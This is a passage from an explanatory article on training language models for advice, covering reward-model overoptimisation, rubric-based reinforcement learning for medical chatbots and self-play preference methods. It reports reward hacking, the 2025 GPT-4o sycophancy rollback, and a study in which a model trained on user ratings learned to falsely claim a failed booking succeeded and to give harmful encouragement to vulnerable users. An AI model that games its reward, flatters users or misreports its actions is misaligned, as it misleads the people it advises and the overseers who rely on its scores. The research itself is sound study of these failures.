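Karpathy also wrote that nobody had convincingly shown reinforcement learning with real rewards on a language model, at scale, in an open domain. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning for problems with checkable answers, such as maths and programming. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training*, he still considered reward functions unreliable and easy to game, and saw more promise in interactive environments where a model acts and gets feedback on the consequences.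 His original complaint, that an objective reward is hard to define for an ambiguous question, still applies to advice.

### How quality rises and then falls

Karpathy's second worry was that a program will learn to fool the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which tested what happens as a program relies more heavily on a reward model's scores. The language models they used are long out of date, but later work still builds on their experimental design.

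Tracking true quality with human raters would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those choices. They then used a proxy to pick the best of N answers, or trained a language model to score well on it, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. As N increased or training continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

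For best-of-N sampling, the gain in gold score followed

d · (a − b · d)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of straying used in the Diplomacy work. Here it compares the answers that win the selection with the model's ordinary answers. It has an exact formula if no two scores tie. An answer whose score beats a fraction *u* of the model's answers becomes N · u^(N−1) times as likely to be returned. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

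KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero, which is at d = a/(2b), and the gain there is a²/(4b). With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gains are:

| Answers generated | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

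In this example, picking the best of 60,000 answers is barely better than picking the best of four. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then predicted the results of a later test with 60,000 well.

Random scoring errors can't explain the fall, because independent bell-curve noise, the case the r · σ · E(N) formula covers, shrinks the gains from selection but never reverses them. Gao and colleagues link such noise to *a* and attribute *b* mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

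Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. With reinforcement learning, the gold score also rose and then fell, following a slightly different curve, d · (a − b · log d). A penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping the training early, and did not raise the gold score at a given distance from that model. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings.

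Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model at *k* evenly spaced stages would add b · d · log k to the final gold score, under simplifying assumptions they did not test. Such retraining is the closest RLHF comes to how finished games correct AlphaGo Zero's value estimate, but people have to judge new answers at every stage.

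The experiment also leaves out a problem that matters a great deal for advice. As Gao and colleagues point out, the labels used to train a preference model may differ from what people really want. The experiment treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so it measured only how far a proxy departs from its labels.

### Selection rules that stop the fall

Some developers do without a separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods overoptimise too, and that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fits them well. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem.

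True quality can rise and then fall as selection increases, but *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three other possibilities: it can keep rising, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. Developers therefore can't assume that a little selection is safe. They have to measure true quality at several levels of selection, which is hard to do for advice.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of training data to the picture. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, performance grew roughly in proportion to

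√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Once K exceeds log M, only more data helps, and it helps slowly. Going from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises the square root of log M by about 3%.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-N sampling can get worse once N passes a threshold, and they designed a selection rule that avoids this. Their "pessimistic" rule discounts high scores on answers the model would rarely write. It limits how far the selected answers can differ from the model's usual ones, so generating more answers eventually stops changing the result.

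Pessimism does not remove the limit that the reward model's errors impose. Huang and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, every selection method falls short of the best achievable quality by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error and C grows as good answers become rarer. If the model writes an excellent answer one time in 100, C is 100 for a selector that would return only those. A typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 then allows a shortfall of 0.125, however many answers the software generates.

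In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply pessimism to each answer separately. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network does this badly on a new answer, that answer is probably unlike the typical ones, so they subtract a penalty from its score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and MATH-500) and one set of reasoning puzzles (BigBench-Hard). The last three columns are for 512 answers per question.

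| Test | Reward model at its best N | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the damage on GSM8K and some of it on the other two tests. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model and returning the most typical answer (last column) worked better than combining the two. Typical answers to a maths problem are often right, which is also why voting works. For the knee question, the most typical answer is probably the standard leaflet. A reply that addressed something unusual about the person would be atypical, so the penalty might lower its score.

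A simpler safeguard is to pick at random among the high-scoring candidates, giving higher scores a greater chance. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidates per choice, and reported a modest benefit. No single degree of randomness worked best for both safety and task success.

These methods can probably stop a large search from making advice worse, but they can't turn a weak reward model into a good one. Chen and colleagues found that the scores they tested correlated only weakly with quality on legal and other professional tasks.

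### When the person advised gives the rating

Developers can also ask users what they thought of an answer. This feedback is free and plentiful, and it comes from the person who has the problem. But it led to a well-known failure in late April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

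The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. A post on its developer forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

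OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings, so how much they contributed to the problem is uncertain. But even a slight preference among users could have a large effect after training. Suppose the original model writes agreeable and candid answers equally often, and users prefer the agreeable one 55% of the time, which is a score gap of 0.20 in the Bradley-Terry formula. Under the trade-off from the Diplomacy section, training multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(0.20/λ), where λ sets the penalty for straying from the original model. The trained model then writes agreeable answers 55% of the time if λ is 1, and 88% of the time if λ is 0.1.

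For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a safety-trained 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model's attempt to book a ticket failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because the simulation rewarded it when they went ahead and enjoyed themselves.

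The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in therapy-like conversations vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background details and give them that encouragement, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. An average rating or a spot check of ordinary conversations would probably miss this. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harm only slightly. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

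The researchers built the simulated users to be exploitable, and they admit that some of the set-ups are unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training on ratings can produce if some users reward bad advice, but it doesn't measure how common such users are.

### What flattering advice does to people

Experiments with people suggest that it isn't only a vulnerable few who like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

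Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured the effects. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to the supportive version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

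Participants nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chats they also trusted the supportive chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Making the tone warmer or more neutral did not affect how much the replies changed people's views of the dispute, and neither did telling people that a reply came from an AI.

For their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as the opposite. A chatbot that always disapproves is also a poor adviser, so users had some reason to mark it down. The study had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the wrong, and the researchers did not follow up to see whether anyone made amends.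 The results are good evidence that people reward agreement over blanket disapproval, but weaker evidence that they would reward it over balanced advice.

### Rating an answer before the result is known

A user who clicks thumbs-up usually does so within a minute or two of reading the answer, but it may take a year to find out whether the advice about the knee was good. The rating can therefore reflect only what the user can see at the time, such as whether the answer is clear, sounds confident, is kind and fits what they already believed. They asked because they did not know the answer, so they will find it hard to notice an error and even harder to notice an omission. A reply that leaves out the warning about a locking knee is shorter and sounds more reassuring than one that includes it.

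Williams and colleagues give this delay as one reason user feedback can reward harmful answers, along with users' limited view of what the chatbot has done. Asking people later, once they have seen some consequences, could help, though they still can't know how the knee would have done otherwise.

Immediate ratings can still help developers find some faults. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users can tell when an answer misunderstood their question, ignored something they had said or was too long to follow. Developers could then rely on another signal to judge whether the advice was sound.

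### Reward models for one kind of writing

The evidence against reward models comes mostly from general-purpose ones, and a model built for one domain can do much better. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on stories, which have no correct answer either. The test used 1,133 sets of four stories, each with one preferred story that people had checked or chosen. Several existing reward models picked that story less often than the 25% expected by chance, with the lowest at 14.9%. The best existing system, the general language model GPT-4o acting as a judge, reached 66.3%. The researchers' own reward model, with only 8 billion parameters, reached 75.0%.

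The researchers also tested their reward model in best-of-N sampling. A language model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked all 16. The new reward model and an existing one each picked a story, and the new model's pick ranked lower in fewer than 30% of cases. This is direct evidence that a specialised reward model can pick better open-ended writing than a general one. It doesn't show how close the new model's picks came to the best of the 16, and the researchers did not test whether quality falls when the model chooses from hundreds of stories.

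Most of the gain probably came from the training data. Xia and colleagues built about 100,000 pairs of stories, some based on the readership of published stories. For roughly 30,000 pairs, they had a language model damage a human-written story in a specific way, such as by changing only the ending, and labeled the original as better. Because the two versions were otherwise similar, the reward model had to learn what the change had spoiled.

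Medical advice, unlike a story, isn't meant to be enjoyed, so a model of patients' preferences would not be enough. But the method of damaging good examples might still work for medicine. A doctor could delete the warning about a locking knee from a good reply and mark the shortened version as worse, even though many patients would prefer it.

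## Can expert panels and written criteria stand in for a win?

When a doctor marks the knee reply without the locking warning as worse, that judgment covers only one pair of replies. If the doctor instead writes down that a good reply must contain the warning, software can check for it in every reply a model generates. Developers now use rubrics of such criteria to test and train medical chatbots.

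### How HealthBench scores an answer

Most research on medical rubrics relies on HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each one. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) describes two smaller versions. HealthBench Consensus uses only 34 important criteria, each validated several times. HealthBench Hard consists of difficult conversations, on which leading models scored 32%.

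Criteria that describe something an answer should do carry positive points, and criteria that describe a fault carry negative points. An AI judge reads the conversation, the answer and the rubric, and decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. The usual score is

Σ w·s / (sum of the positive w)

where *w* is the number of points for a criterion and *s* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

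The judge needs precise instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) includes the ones it used. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them, but if the criterion introduces examples with "such as", one example is enough. For a criterion with negative points, the judge reports whether the fault is present, not whether the answer is good.

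Suppose a chatbot tells the person with the bad knee: "Try three months of supervised exercise before you decide. If the knee still stops you doing things you care about, surgery may be worth it, although it carries risks such as infection." An invented rubric might grade it like this:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Recommends supervised exercise before deciding on surgery | +6 | Yes |
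| B. Says that a knee that suddenly locks needs prompt attention | +6 | No |
| C. Names a risk of the operation, such as infection | +4 | Yes |
| D. Mentions a general measure, such as keeping a healthy weight | +4 | No |
| E. Advises for or against surgery without knowing the diagnosis | −5 | Disputed |

The positive points total 20, and the answer earns 10 of them. One doctor may read "before you decide" as leaving the decision open, which gives a score of 50%. Another may read it as advice against surgery for now, a fault that takes off 5 points and lowers the score to 25%. The scores also depend on the formula. Mahmoud and colleagues' version awards points for avoiding a fault and divides by all 25 points, which changes the two doctors' scores to 60% and 40%.

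### How often the graders agree

Disagreements like this are common. The same comparison of frontier models cites MedHELM, a collection of medical tests. Clinicians' ratings in MedHELM had an intraclass correlation of 0.43 with one another, where 1 means full agreement. The correlation between a jury of AI judges and the clinicians was 0.47. In another test, ER-Reason, physicians gave a final diagnosis exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time.

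Graders agree more easily on single criteria than on overall ratings, but their agreement is still far from perfect. Mahmoud and colleagues compared AI judges with medical experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail verdicts. They used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising passes and failures and reaches 100 for a perfect match. Three leading models scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and the older, cheaper GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The researchers say the leading models' agreement with the experts falls within the range reported for human graders on HealthBench.

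So a good AI judge seems to disagree with an expert about as often as another expert would, at least on answers from models that weren't trained to score well with that judge. Developers therefore lose little by using AI judges to grade answers, apart from whatever biases those judges share.

Disagreement between experts also limits how much a search can gain from their ratings. If each clinician's rating is the true quality plus an independent error, and two clinicians' ratings correlate at 0.43, then each correlates with true quality at √0.43, or about 0.66. By the best-of-N formula, a clinician choosing among sixteen answers would gain 1.16 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for a perfect selector. The clinician's figure is probably too high, because clinicians may agree less when rating competent answers to the same question, and because the calculation counts any mistake they share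 as true quality.

### Where current models stand

*InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison of medical tests and models, dropped the original HealthBench because its scores no longer separated models well. It kept a successor, HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases in which a clinician consults a chatbot. Physicians again wrote a rubric for each case, but the scoring adjusts for the length of the answer, so a model can't raise its score simply by writing more.

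*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reports a score of 63.4% for Astra on this test and 60.5% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's runs of competitors' models, Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9%, the newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 52.1%. These results call for caution because OpenAI built the test and used one of its own models to grade the Claude answers. But Astra also ranked first in all six named medical specialties in the separate runs in *InclusionMed*, among ten models that included the more recent Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

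In those runs, the ten models' median score was 69.1 for communicating with patients, 55.5 for clinical decisions and 47.0 for medical calculations. All ten did worse in surgical specialties than in internal medicine, with medians of 51.5 and 58.2. The final set of tests in *InclusionMed* has none aimed mainly at advising patients and members of the public, such as the person with the bad knee.

Physicians' answers may score lower than those of any of these models. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a leaderboard that collects results from elsewhere, lists 43.7 for physicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59 for a version of ChatGPT made for clinicians. If these second-hand figures are right, models already beat doctors at meeting criteria that doctors wrote. Whether the models' advice is better depends on how closely the criteria track good advice. Experiments that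 train models on rubrics cast doubt on how closely they do.

### Training on a rubric

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning with rubric scores as the reward. They had GPT-4o write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers. Meeting an essential criterion counted for 1.0, an important one for 0.7 and an optional one for 0.3, while avoiding a pitfall counted for 0.9.

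Training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes 16 answers to each question and the judge scores them all. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training favours answers with a positive advantage. This resembles a contest among copies of the model, but with a judge using a checklist to decide the result.

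Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning the rubric into a reward. In one, the judge checks each criterion and a formula adds up the points. In the other, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better, and the model trained with it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's marks without a rubric.

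A second experiment used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing:

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's mark, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| A judge's mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
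| An AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The AI-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' own when the AI had a good reference answer to work from. Without one, the benefit shrank by nearly four points. Writing a good answer takes experts less work than writing a set of weighted criteria, so having AI write the rubrics could save them a lot of time.

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to get more from the same rubrics in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*. They trained models on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, rewarding one category of criteria at a time, such as accuracy or completeness. At all four model sizes, these models scored 1.1 to 2.6 points higher out of 100 than models trained on the ordinary weighted sum of all the categories. The researchers argue that adding up categories blurs the differences between answers,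 and the weighted sum did vary less within each group of answers to the same prompt (a variance of 0.10, against 0.16 to 0.20 for single categories). But GRPO rescales each group's scores anyway, so this may not be the whole explanation. The test also used HealthBench rubrics, so the gains don't show whether the answers improved in ways the rubrics leave out.

### When the judge gives credit too easily

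In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had found with reward models. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to HealthBench Hard. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

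GPT-4o-mini's marks rose while the other judge's fell, which suggests that the model was learning to score well with GPT-4o-mini in particular. A stricter judge would give lower marks throughout, but strictness alone would not make its marks fall as GPT-4o-mini's rose. Late in training, the model's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the same problem criterion by criterion. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and asked three leading models to check them. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of these judgments early in medical training and 65% later on. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. With the weaker judge, the share rose in the same way whether the model being trained had 7, 14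 or 32 billion parameters.

Among more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria, 36% were only partly met by the answer. In another 35%, the judge inferred something the answer did not state, and in 29% it accepted a near match. A lenient judge might, for example, credit "see your doctor if anything changes" as a warning about the knee locking.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses in their judges to control which one the model could exploit, which neither experiment above did. One judge added a bonus to the score of any answer that included self-praise. Training without the bonus raised a 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with it lowered the score to 36.1. On HealthBench, the model never learned to exploit another planted weakness, a bonus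 for one particular layout. The researchers attribute this to how rarely such layouts appear in medical answers.

### Why criteria invite padding

A stronger judge fixes only some of this. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with one, then had the three leading models compare its answers with those of the untrained version. These models preferred the trained version's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained version's on 78.4% when they didn't.

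On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The judges in the comparison without a rubric had instructions to mark down padding and count false claims, which explains some of their preference for the shorter answers. The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss, because people don't want longer answers that contain more mistakes.

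*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger reversal, using criteria that physicians wrote. After the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, its coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's conversation-specific rubrics, and appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which concern the central decision, such as whether the answer is clear that the person should go to hospital. The same AI judge graded both, so a difference between judges can't explain the gap.

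The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in a long text.

The likely cause is that a weighted sum gives a fixed number of points for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. In the knee example, a reply that avoids fault E, recommends exercise and warns about locking scores 12 out of 20. A reply that also avoids fault E but omits the locking warning scores 14 if it mentions exercise, infection and body weight. Deciding which warning this person needs takes medical judgement, while a line about body weight fits almost any answer about knees.

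The researchers tested this incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding a needless high-risk test changed the reward by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, so the judge's scores barely reflected the missing recommendation.

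The content of the rubrics has a similar effect. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from their training data and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% depended on whether claims were true or on leaving something out. For HealthBench the figures were 76.1% and 22.5%. An expert who can list ten things a good answer should mention still can't list every way an answer could mislead. During training, the share of criteria about including something that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

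Length alone does not explain the damage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the maximum length during training, which made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness. A short answer can still focus on the wrong things, so the length adjustment in HealthBench Professional probably removes only part of the problem.

These experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and AI judges gave nearly all the verdicts. The effect also varied by subject. In the same study, rubric training lowered appropriateness in medicine, science and general dialogue but raised it by 16 points in writing, a difference the researchers can't explain.

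### Remedies, and how much they recover

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a remedy, ProRubric, that changes how the points add up. A language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that match stages of a medical decision. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all of the group's criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels its points if the answer does something such as delay urgent care, whatever else the answer contains.

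For the knee, one group might contain the exercise advice, the locking warning and the avoidance of fault E, worth 17 points together. The other would contain the surgical risk and the general measure, worth 8. The reply with the warning now scores 17 out of 25, and the one that replaced the warning with items worth fewer points scores 8.

The results for the 4-billion-parameter model were:

| Version | Appropriateness | Coverage |
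|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Judge gives one mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric recovers 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that ordinary rubric training loses. Giving a single mark for the whole rubric works just as well in medicine, which fits the preference for single marks that Gunjal and colleagues found. The untrained model still scores far higher on appropriateness, partly because it gives cautious answers that miss most of the other criteria.

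The researchers attribute the remaining loss to the groups themselves, whose points are still added up, so extra material still raises the score. But the table is also consistent with the explanation that Mahmoud and colleagues prefer, that rubrics omit important faults, which rearranging the criteria can't penalise.

In the same study, training the model to imitate the answers published with the rubrics gave an appropriateness of 66.3 and a HealthBench score of 35.1, at least as good as ProRubric on both. Imitation lowered the model's score on medical exam questions by 5.7 points, however, while ProRubric lowered it by almost nothing. Imitation had come last in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, so the result depends heavily on whose answers the model copies. Self-play beat imitation in Go, but training with these rubrics has not yet produced a comparable advantage in medicine.

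Yang and colleagues keep the weighted sum but ignore a random selection of criteria at each training step. They score all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison among them stays fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time.

Suppose one answer leads its group's average by 6 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of counting, both leads average 3 points. But the standard deviation is 3 points for the first answer and about 1.2 for the second, so training gets a steadier signal from the answer that leads on several criteria.

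Dropping half the criteria raised the average score given by the stronger judge late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench Hard and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none. The method worked better when it dropped similar criteria together, because otherwise a near-duplicate often remained and the model could still earn reward with the same trick. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the score to 27.0%.

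Dropout mostly slows the decline. The peak was about the same with it (31.5%) as without it (31.2%), so a developer could have done about as well by stopping training without dropout at the right moment. Knowing when to stop requires a stronger judge or some other warning sign. In this experiment, the stronger judge cost 20 times as much to run as the training judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a test that takes little compute and shows developers when a model has stopped learning from a rubric. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and they compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric requires without seeing it. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The test can't detect faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

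### Which limits more money can remove

Expert time is the easiest of the limits to overcome with money. One pass through Gunjal and colleagues' training questions produces about 320,000 answers. Grading them by hand at five minutes each would take nearly 27,000 hours, or 13 years of full-time work for one doctor. At an assumed $150 an hour, this would cost about $4 million, which a large AI company could afford but most university groups could not. Rubrics reduce the cost because an expert writes the criteria once and software applies them to any number of answers.

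Companies such as Scale AI already pay specialists to write and grade material for AI developers. Scale's researchers led three of the studies above (*Rubrics as Rewards*, *Rubric Dropout* and the one by Mahmoud and colleagues). The company has a commercial interest in rubrics, although its finding that AI-written rubrics can match those written by physicians is unlikely to help it sell more of physicians' time.

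Paying for more experts resolves only some of their disagreements. If two doctors differ because one was tired or misread the answer, a larger panel will average out the error. But they may also differ because one puts more weight on avoiding an unnecessary knee operation and the other on ending a year of pain. A hundred more doctors would show how the profession divides on that question but wouldn't settle it, and the patient's own preference matters most.

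Omissions are the hardest flaws to remove from a rubric. More experts reading more answers will find faults that are not in the rubric, and developers can add them to it. But each round of training favours the faults it still omits, so the experts would have to keep reading new answers for as long as training continued.

A new question is harder still, because nobody has written a rubric for it. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their untrained model, when it was shown the criteria, satisfied about 75% of them by weight in medicine, far more than the model trained with the weak judge did without seeing them. Given the criteria, the model could mostly write what the experts wanted. But when a person asks about a knee and doesn't mention their job on a building site, somebody would first have to realise that the job matters.

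## Can AI judges, debates or tournaments create a contest to win?

An AI judge can pick the better of two replies about the knee even if nobody has written a rubric for the question. Advice could therefore become a contest in which a model writes two replies and the judge picks the winner. Every reply then has an opponent of similar strength, as in Go self-play, and every comparison produces a verdict. But that verdict is a language model's opinion, whereas in Go the rules decide who won.

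### Advice as a two-player game

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, treat the contest as a game between two language models. Both receive the same question and each writes an answer. A player's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its answer, so the two payoffs always add up to 1. The goal is the policy π that achieves

max over π, min over π′, of the average P(y preferred to y′)

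where *y* is an answer from π and *y′* is an answer from a rival policy π′. In words, the aim is to do as well as possible against the most dangerous rival. Game theorists call this a minimax solution. Since a policy playing against its own copy wins half the time, the best possible guarantee is 50%: on average, no rival beats the minimax policy more than half the time.

The minimax solution matters because a single best answer need not exist. Suppose a chatbot can give three replies about the knee. Reply A recommends exercise first, reply B recommends the operation, and reply C sets out both options and leaves the choice to the reader. A hundred judges rank them like this:

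| Judges | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | A | B |
| 25 | B | C | A |

Reply A beats reply B by 75 votes to 25, B beats C by 65 to 35, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Each judge ranks the three replies consistently, but the group's preferences form a cycle. Whichever reply the chatbot returns, most judges would have preferred one of the others.

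A reward model gives each reply one score, so it can't represent the circle. If it learned from equal numbers of comparisons between each pair, it would score A highest because A wins the most votes overall, even though 60 of the 100 judges prefer C to A.

The minimax solution is to pick a reply at random, with fixed probabilities. When three replies beat each other in a circle, each reply's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Suppose that, with 100 votes in each contest, B beats C by 30 votes, C beats A by 20 and A beats B by 50. The policy then returns A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50%. Against a rival that always returns A, it wins 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 25% + 0.5 × 60% = 50% of the votes. It also wins 50% against a rival that always returns B or always returns C.

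Choosing replies at random makes sense in a game but is an odd way to advise someone, because a person who asks twice might hear "have the operation" one day and "try exercise" the next. The probabilities reflect only how the judges' preferences divide, so they don't indicate which treatment works. If one reply beats each of the others, the minimax policy returns it every time. The policy randomizes only when preferences run in a circle.

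It is unclear how often preferences about real advice form circles. Wu and colleagues point to psychological experiments from 1969 in which people's choices were inconsistent. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) cites a proof that circles arise with high probability under one mathematical model of preference. Neither measures how doctors or patients compare medical replies.

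### Training a model on its own contests

To find the minimax policy, Wu and colleagues use an update that raises the probability of answers that beat the model's current answers:

new probability of *y* ∝ old probability of *y* · exp(η · win rate of *y*)

The number η sets the size of each step. If the knee chatbot starts by giving each reply a third of the time, A wins 55% of its contests, C 48% and B 47%, so A becomes more common. C then wins more often because it is compared with A more often, and as C becomes more common, B wins more often too. In theory, the policy's average over many small steps approaches the minimax probabilities.

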